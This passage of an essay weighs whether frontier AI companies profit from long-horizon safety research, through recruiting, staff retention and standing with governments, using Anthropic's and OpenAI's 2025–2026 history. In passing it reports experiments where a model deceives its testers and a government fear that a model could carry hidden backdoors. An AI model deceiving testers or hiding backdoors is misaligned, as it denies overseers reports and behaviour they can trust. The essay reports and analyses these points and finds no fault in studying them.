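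The wage discount should also shrink as a company grows. Suppose a start-up needs 50 engineers and 200 suitable people care strongly about its mission. It can fill every post with people who would accept lower pay. If it grows to need 2,000 engineers, most of the new ones won't care about the mission, and it has to pay them the full market rate. It could still pay the original 50 less, but they would resent earning less for the same job once they found out. Anthropic was like the start-up in 2021 and is much closer to the larger company in 2026.

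Shares make the discount hard to observe even then. An engineer who took a modest salary and a block of shares in 2021 may have sacrificed nothing, given what the shares are worth now. Whether they were being generous or making a shrewd bet depends on what they expected at the time. Asking them today is unlikely to settle it, because people who became rich at a company with a noble purpose have reason to remember that purpose as their motive. Burbano notes a related problem, which is that people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from their real choices, especially when one answer makes them look generous. Surveys of why AI researchers chose their employers have the same weakness.

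### What company leaders have written

Some AI leaders have thought of research policy as a way to recruit. In a 2016 email that OpenAI published in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing the organization's science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. He also expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

The email is better evidence of motive than anything said on a podcast, because Sutskever was writing privately to the organization's other leaders. It also includes a plan to drop the policy later, which suggests he saw openness as a means to an end. But OpenAI was a nonprofit then, and the email is about publishing science in general. The freedom to publish is close to what Stern's biologists gave up pay for, and it appeals to people with no particular interest in safety. An equally frank email about interpretability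 would support the commercial-demand explanation much more strongly.

Amodei said that rivals started interpretability teams after losing recruits to Anthropic. If he is right, several companies believed in the recruiting benefit enough to spend money on it. But we have only his account of their reasons, and they may also have wanted the expertise to use what Anthropic publishes.

The prospectus shows another way to appeal to staff who worry about safety. Anthropic plans to issue a special class of shares to employees other than the co-founders, with votes on a few matters and no claim on the profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects most of the directors, and the founders hold just over half of the votes on most other matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An engineer who worries about where the company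 is heading might value such a vote more than another paper on how neural networks work internally. The shares cost Anthropic very little, though it may have created them for different reasons.

### Cheaper ways to attract the same people

A company should credit its safety team only with the gains that cheaper attractions would not have produced. Suppose n people outside the team each accept d dollars a year less because of it. Another m people join who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and each of them earns the company v dollars a year more than the next candidate would have. The total gain is nd + mv dollars a year. If a good mission statement alone would have produced 80% of that, the company should credit the team with only the other 20%, which has to exceed the team's cost.

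The experiments support this objection better than they support the recruiting argument. Burbano's Mechanical Turk workers read a few lines about charity that they had no way of checking. If AI engineers were as easily persuaded, a company could attract them with a moving statement about the future of humanity and spend the $100 million on computing power instead.

Applicants probably aren't easily impressed by a mission statement, since every frontier company can publish a fine one. The field is also small enough for people to hear when a company breaks its promises. The resignation of Coxon, who had seen two of these companies from the inside, made news around the world. A company that advertises its commitment to safety but neglects its research would attract some idealists at first, then have to explain the neglect to them. Research that costs real money is harder to fake than a mission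 statement, which is the best reason to think it adds to the statement's appeal.

But a company can take other costly steps besides research, such as delaying a model or turning away profitable business, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those steps give a worried engineer more direct evidence of how managers behave when safety and money conflict. A company can spend heavily on interpretability and still release every model as fast as possible.

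Hiring one famous safety researcher might also attract staff for less money than a team would. Many people would join a company to work near someone they admire, and one celebrated researcher costs far less than fifty ordinary ones. But well-known safety researchers seldom want to work alone. They are likely to ask for colleagues, computing power and the freedom to choose their own problems, so the company may have to fund a team anyway. Relying on one person is also risky. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, as Nolan reported, and when a famous person leaves, the company can lose both their reputation and the staff who admired them.

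Even after these deductions, a safety team could pay for itself by attracting a handful of exceptional people. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A researcher whose idea saved 0.01% of that would save the company $80 million. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so it has little need to economize on salaries. It needs people whom its rivals also want, and those rivals can offer a great deal of money, as Meta did in 2025. If a few of the best engineers would refuse such an offer because they trust Anthropic's safety work, the team is worth far more than it costs.

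This is the most plausible form of the recruiting argument, but it depends on very few people. Each of them has to be much better than the next candidate, work on the product, and have chosen the company for its long-horizon research rather than its leaders, shares or computing power. One such person could justify the budget for a year, but a company might employ hundreds of safety-motivated engineers without any of them meeting all three conditions.

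AI companies may come to need fewer people. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. If this continues, a company will gain less from being popular with engineers in general. It would still compete for the few people who decide what the models work on, and some of them may care a great deal about how carefully the company does that work.

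## Retention: what the data on staff moves show

A safety team can help a company recruit for as long as outsiders believe in the team, but it helps keep staff only if the company goes on treating safety the way it said it would. Applicants judge a company mostly by what it promises, while someone who has worked there for a year knows which teams got computing power and whether managers ever delayed a release.

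As with recruiting, the payoff comes from people outside the safety team, but most published figures on staff moves mix them with safety researchers.

### Who stays, and how anyone knows

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% stayed at Anthropic for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

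If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic's 80% retention after two years means that about 11% leave each year, and OpenAI's 67% means about 18%. At the invented company with 2,000 technical staff, the difference is about 150 departures a year, and its safety team broke even by preventing 20. So if long-horizon research explained a seventh of the gap, such a team could pay for itself through retention alone. But OpenAI also had long-horizon researchers in those years, so this is not a comparison between a company with a safety team and one without.

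The figures also have some ordinary weaknesses. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may get dates wrong. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately. The eight-to-one ratio may partly reflect company size. If SignalFire compared numbers of people rather than rates, a company with four times as many engineers as its rival would lose four times as many to it, even if engineers at both were equally likely to move.

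SignalFire (2026), the firm's next annual report, did not update the retention figures, but it put yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, lower than the 11% implied for Anthropic. The earlier figure for Meta, one of those large companies, implies 20% a year. Attrition rates depend heavily on which staff are counted, because engineers leave less often than other staff and people in their first two years may leave more often than longer-serving employees.

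Zeki Data, a British company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information. Its main measure is the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results in August. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* summarizes a similar ratio that SignalFire produced for engineers in 2025.

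| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but the two firms must be counting different people or different moves to get ratios as far apart as 2.68 and 22. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, a ratio of 2.68 would mean losing nine people in a year for every ten the company started with, which is inconsistent with keeping 80% of its recruits for two years.

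Ratios of hires to departures are also higher at companies that are growing faster. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 employees and lose 100 of them. If one hires 1,500 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 15 and 2, although their employees were equally likely to leave.

A rough calculation can remove the effect of growth. Net growth equals arrivals minus departures, so departures equal net growth divided by one less than the ratio of arrivals to departures. If Anthropic grew by 152% in 2025, about 7 people left for every 100 it had at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21). OpenAI's staff grew by about 97% a year, which gives about 21 departures per 100 (97 ÷ 4.7). The calculation assumes that both companies grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, better data would probably also show a threefold gap, and the gap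 is in the same direction as SignalFire's. Anthropic seems to have kept its technical staff better than OpenAI did.

### Other reasons to stay

Anthropic's staff had several reasons to stay that did not depend on safety research. One was that many of them were new. When a company grows by 152% in a year, about six in ten of its staff at the end of that year joined during it, and few people quit a job they have just started.

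Companies also usually hand over employees' shares in stages, a process called vesting, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months. The company was worth about $170 billion in the summer of 2025 and roughly ten times as much after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. Ignoring dilution, an engineer with $2 million of unvested shares who left in 2025 would have given up shares later worth about $20 million. Nobody knew the price would rise that much, but many employees surely hoped it would.

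SignalFire credits the autonomy, flexible working and clear career paths that Anthropic offers staff, and Claude's popularity with developers, who like to work on products they use. It does not mention long-horizon research. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, adds that the company's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers. But the example is Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, and keeping safety researchers is not the payoff in question.

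### DeepMind's safety teams did not hold its staff

The data on Google DeepMind don't clearly support the theory that safety research keeps people. Its researchers were doing alignment work by 2017, and it also had an interpretability team. Its two-year retention of 78% seems to fit the theory, but Zeki's ratio for DeepMind fell from about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

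Even the 78% may partly reflect employment contracts. DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, while still paying their salaries. This makes leaving less attractive, and researchers waiting out the ban may still list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn.

Current and former staff told Nolan that the later departures were driven by large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in competitors that had not yet gone public, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Many also disliked what DeepMind had become. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory but ended up building products for Google. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some sensitive papers for six months so that competitors could not use them.

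These complaints are about science rather than safety. They fit the idea that people leave when a company stops doing what it promised, and Stern's finding that biologists would give up pay for scientific freedom. But they suggest that DeepMind could have kept more people by letting them publish and choose their own problems, whatever the subject.

Where people went after leaving DeepMind doesn't suggest that they moved because of safety either. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which has never been known for long-horizon safety research. DeepMind might have lost even more people without its safety teams, but nothing in the figures supports that.

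### What happened when OpenAI broke a promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Nobody had built such a system, so this was long-horizon research. Sutskever and Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's real share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

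Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded their team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

The departures from OpenAI's safety team are weak evidence of how closing such a team affects retention, because its leaders resigned before the company closed it. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the previous November, and had not returned to work after Altman got his job back. The departures are better evidence of the effects of a broken promise and a lost power struggle.

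The departures were still numerous. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on long-term safety remained by August. At the company-wide rate implied by SignalFire's figure, a group of 30 would lose about five people a year. Losing about 14 in several months is far more than chance would produce. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and gave rough numbers, but Goldman names eight people who left, including co-founder John Schulman, in addition to the team's two leaders.

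Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, giving a rival an experienced safety researcher. Some Superalignment staff who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could do similar work, so closing the team did not end all such research there.

Some product staff also left OpenAI, though perhaps not for the same reason. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left and had hired 20 people from OpenAI by the time she announced her start-up in February 2025. Her exit is unlikely to have been a protest about Superalignment's computing power, because she had been involved in the decisions to refuse it. Others were tempted to join Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI reportedly offered some of them more than $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in extra equity to stay.

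Those offers show how much a single departure can matter. Five would cost more than the invented company's entire safety team does in a year. It is less clear that treating the safety team well would have made the offers unnecessary, since people might follow Sutskever for his scientific record, his views on safety, or a large stake in a young company.

Losing the safety researchers may have had little effect on OpenAI's finances in the short run. The company no longer had to pay them, and in 2025 it still hired almost six researchers and engineers for every one who left. The departures could cost it more in the longer run because, as Goldman notes, some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots came from people worried about much more powerful systems.

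OpenAI later closed two smaller groups. AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work), dissolved when its head, Miles Brundage, left after six years at the company. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) lists his departure in a series of similar ones. Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated mission, closed in early 2026. OpenAI transferred the group's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

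The two groups suggest that a company can close a small team with much less trouble than closing Superalignment caused, at least if it finds other jobs for the members and has made them no well-known promise. Neither is a good test of what happens when research stops, because one gave advice and the other promoted a mission.

### The pull of a leader and of money

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days. Employees made no comparable threat when the company closed its Superalignment safety team six months later.

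Employees stood to lose their leader, much of the value of their shares, and perhaps the company, so the letter was not a vote against safety. Signing also carried little risk once most colleagues had signed and Microsoft had offered jobs, whereas the safety researchers actually left. Many signatories would probably have stayed if the board had held firm. But even if only one in ten was prepared to leave, that is several times the number who left over long-term safety.

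The events of the same week drove some safety staff away. Three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats when Altman returned, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal" for him. OpenAI could not have pleased both groups. A manager who cared only about keeping the most staff would have sided with the majority, which was not the group that wanted more caution.

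In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made very large offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said Anthropic's employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop.

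Refusals of Meta's offers are closer to a real test than anything in the retention tables, because someone who refuses a much better offer is giving up money for something. If that something was the company's attitude to safety, that attitude saved Anthropic a great deal of money. But Anthropic's shares later rose tenfold, so people may also have refused Meta because they expected to make more by staying. To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether people with few shares refused as often as people with many, and whether those who refused worked on safety or on the product.

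Meta's record suggests that money attracts staff more easily than it keeps them. In 2025, when Meta was making very large pay offers, Zeki counted only three arrivals for each departure there, compared with 22 at Anthropic. Much of that gap reflects Anthropic's faster growth, but people who joined a company for the highest pay have little reason to stay when another offers more.

### Employees who leave in public

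People who care about safety may voice their concerns as well as quit when they lose faith in their employer. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 in a letter saying "the world is in peril". That same month, the company dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025, so it can't show whether more people left after these events.

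Coxon's resignation in September drew much more attention. He was a pretraining researcher, and the retention argument depends on keeping employees like him. He had joined for Anthropic's safety reputation, according to State of AI, but left after four months.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably their shares had vested. Giving up the money made Coxon harder to dismiss as someone promoting the company. His announcement had more than 115 million views within days.

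Anthropic could hardly have prevented this by running its safety research better or adding another interpretability team. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because a company in a race has to cut corners.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two current safety leaders then supported parts of the departing researcher's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. If a company employs respected safety researchers, the public will believe them when they criticize it.

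That doesn't necessarily make the team a liability, because much of what they said was already known. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan noted in the article on the prospectus. A resignation that repeats the chief executive's own warnings does less damage than one that reveals something new. Coxon's charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly was more harmful, but an ordinary dissatisfied engineer could make it too, though with less effect.

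The financial damage is hard to find. Bankers had discussed a value of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic, and the company was worth somewhat less after its first day of trading, but too many things affect a share price to use the difference as a measure of Coxon's effect. No one has documented an exodus that he started, either. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Many employees are apparently worried enough to protest but still willing to stay.

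OpenAI once tried to control this risk by contract. It made departing employees sign a promise never to criticize the company, under threat of losing their vested shares. When the terms became public in 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it would change the paperwork. The attempt gave critics another reason to distrust the company. It also means that some people who left OpenAI quietly may have held back what they thought about safety.

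Whether a safety team is an asset depends partly on whether the company already has one. A company that never hires safety-motivated people won't suffer an exodus like Superalignment's, so when it considers founding a team, it should count the risk of future resignations against doing so. Once the team exists, the same risk is a reason to keep it and to give it what the company promised. A company could therefore keep funding a team that it would not choose to start again, only because closing it would be worse.

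## Standing with governments

A government that loses trust in a company can investigate it, restrict its exports or tell every agency to stop buying from it, whereas staff can only leave. A little official goodwill could therefore repay the cost of a research team many times over. Regulatory standing covers four gains, and a company can have one without the others. Officials may consult the company's experts, write lighter rules because the company seems responsible, write rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it, or buy its products.

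A company can pursue all four with lobbyists, lawyers and compliance staff. Long-horizon research deserves credit only for what it adds to their work.

### Access to officials

Safety research probably has the most to add in dealings with governments. An official who wants to know whether a model could deceive its testers needs to talk to someone who has studied the problem, and few lobbyists have. When the United States set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, it hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had led the 2017 work on human ratings at OpenAI.

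In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. Both companies employed long-horizon researchers, but they also had the models that officials most wanted to test. A company with equally powerful models and no interpretability team could probably have signed the same agreement. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate models, and the companies' expertise must have counted for more in that work.

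The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts with the backing of 30 countries and published in January 2025, cites papers by company researchers. Such citations give a company some influence over how officials understand the dangers of AI. But they are a weak form of standing, because the report also cites many academics who have no products to sell or regulators to satisfy.

The expertise officials want has also changed. In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Both new names suggest more interest in issues like hacking and weapons than in whether a future system might escape human control.

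By late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when".

The government had announced the discoveries three days earlier, and not very smoothly. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA alone issued a notice describing "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Markets were unsettled for a week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described in *The world is not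 ending* how the Trump administration and the companies then worked together to calm them.

Few companies get this close to officials. But the access came from having powerful models and testing what they can do before release. Such tests are safety work on the next product rather than long-horizon research. A company with the same models and tests but no interpretability researchers would have had the same news to give officials.

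The access didn't depend on good relations either. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and in March the department had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### Lighter rules

If safety research leads legislators to let AI companies mostly regulate themselves, every company benefits, including those that paid for none of the research. Suppose five companies each gain $50 million from the lighter rules, and one of them spent $100 million on the research. That company loses $50 million, while its rivals gain a combined $200 million. A trade association could sensibly pay for research on these grounds, but a single company would do so only if it expected a very large share of the gain, or if officials treated it better than its rivals.

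Officials can favour a company by, for example, inspecting it less often or believing its account of an accident. Outsiders would find such leniency hard to see, and no public record shows an AI company receiving it because of its research.

A company can also gain when legislators copy what it already does. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic had published its responsible scaling policy two years earlier, so the law required little new of it. Researchers who understand the dangers can help write such a policy. Still, other companies soon produced similar ones, according to Amodei, and a company doesn't need a large long-horizon team to write one.

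This payoff also depends on who governs. Officials who want few rules for anyone have little leniency left to offer the careful.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the companies want more rules. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and one way to do this is through a fixed cost of compliance. If a law had required audits and paperwork costing $10 million a year, Anthropic would have paid about 0.015% of its revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have paid half.

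At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people ought to ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025) took up the remark in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* and argued that each large company's position on safety follows its investments. He wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had put billions into closed models and wanted control, while Meta gave its models away and praised openness. Harrison invests in start-ups, so his own position also fits his financial interests.

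In October 2025, after a co-founder of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of AI, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied within days, pointing out that the California law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

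The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker answer to the whole charge, because an incumbent may worry more about a rival with $1 billion in revenue than about one with $20 million. But $10 million would be only 1% of the larger rival's revenue, so it would do little to hold that rival back.

The critics' argument can hold even if the fear is sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol when the shops were shut. An AI company may employ some people with moral motives and others with commercial ones, and some employees may have both.

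Some safety research does fit the regulatory capture argument. An experiment in which a model deceives its testers will worry a legislator more than a lobbyist's warning, so a company that wanted stricter rules would find such experiments useful. Published interpretability research would be much less useful to it, because good methods make it cheaper for smaller companies to show that their models are safe. Regulatory capture therefore explains public talk about danger better than it explains years of spending on interpretability.

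### Government contracts before 2026

Until early 2026 Anthropic was a well-regarded government supplier. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that neither side disputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

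Long-horizon research seems to have done little to earn governments' trust. The vetting was about security. Agencies praised Claude's performance, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies ran their own tests on new models before using them. Alignment work presumably made Claude more reliable, but reliability is a product benefit that any buyer would pay for.

The sums are also modest. Even if Anthropic had won the whole agreement because of its safety research, the agreement would have brought in at most $100 million a year. That equals the cost of the hypothetical company's safety team, and Anthropic would still have had to pay for the computing behind the service.

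### The break with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained in emails to the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

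Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

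Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began cutting off Claude.

Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

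Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, in addition to worrying its business customers. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was asking the judge for protection. She suspended the measures in her court's jurisdiction on March 26, so nobody found out what they would have cost. But even $2 billion is twenty times the yearly cost of the hypothetical safety team.

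Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's help throughout. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei had talks at the White House that month. The court record includes news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. As with the cryptography findings, officials dealt with Anthropic because of what its models could do.

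### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. Section 3252, the older law, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the risk may come from "any person", and challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

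Anthropic won the first case on August 27. The district judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and she set aside the label under Section 3252. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, and no one at the department had called them a security risk. In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose internal workings nobody can fully inspect.

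In the second case, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the exclusion during its review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

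The majority also found no retaliation, based on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the ruling. Anthropic had argued for safety and for limits on use since its founding, yet the department took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it a share of a large contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted against the company only when the company refused the contract term.

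The two courts disagree about why Anthropic lost its standing with the government. The district judge attributed the loss mainly to the company's public criticism of the government, and the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a term that the military considered essential. Neither court suggested that interpretability research, or any other study of long-term dangers, was a cause.

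Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate sabotage, not a contractor who openly enforces limits the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands.

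Fifteen outside groups or individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military leaders, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one filed in support of the government. Anthropic's reputation for being careful had some value if it helped win this support, though many of the supporters seem to have filed to defend free speech or the rights of contractors.

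### Where research entered the case

Alignment work came up in the D.C. Circuit, where it counted against Anthropic. Judge Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles and values, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The district judge had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

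Government lawyers said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to act on the company's "moral and policy judgments". A company that is good at giving a model values can look dangerous to a buyer who wants a model with no views of its own. Training Claude on a constitution is now product safety work, but it grew out of alignment research. Other companies' long-horizon research may one day displease a government buyer in the same way.

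Interpretability might help address Michael's worry that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". If researchers could examine a model's internals and reliably show that it has none, the Pentagon would have a reason to pay for their methods. That would be an ordinary commercial payoff from providing something a customer wants, and it would depend little on a reputation for caution.

### Export controls and "political backlash"

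Like the Pentagon, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic in 2026, putting export controls on two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

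Anthropic had worked with the government during the review, and its access to officials may have shortened the restrictions, but it didn't prevent them. Powerful models worry security officials no matter who makes them, and a company's safety record may affect how quickly it can resolve those concerns more than whether they arise.

In its prospectus that October, Anthropic warned investors that its policy positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company thought possible, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The company also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that the export controls would return.

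Lawyers draft such warnings broadly because shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out, so the list is a poor guide to what will happen. But one part describes the past. Anthropic wrote that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians. It also expects to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups.

That behavior makes more sense if the company's managers believe what they say about safety, or expect a later government to reward them for it, than if they say it only to win official favour.

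### A careful reputation and a research programme

The events of 2026 showed that a reputation for caution does not reliably win favour with governments. Anthropic had perhaps the strongest such reputation of any frontier company and the worst relations with Washington. A costly signal can accurately reveal a quality and still do harm if the audience doesn't want that quality. By giving up business to keep its two limits, Anthropic showed that it would sometimes put its own judgment above a customer's orders, and Hegseth was looking for suppliers who wouldn't do that.

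The weaker claim that caution pleases officials who want caution still holds. In 2024, Anthropic was one of the first companies to sign an agreement with the US government's AI safety institute. A reputation for caution that loses value under one government may regain it under a later one. Managers who count on this are betting on elections, and should value the reputation with that risk in mind.

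The same events are much weaker evidence against a payoff from long-horizon research. Anthropic had its interpretability team both when it won the $200 million agreement in July 2025 and when the agreement broke down in February 2026, so the team's existence can't explain the change. OpenAI, which has also paid for long-horizon research, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so having such researchers evidently didn't disqualify a supplier.

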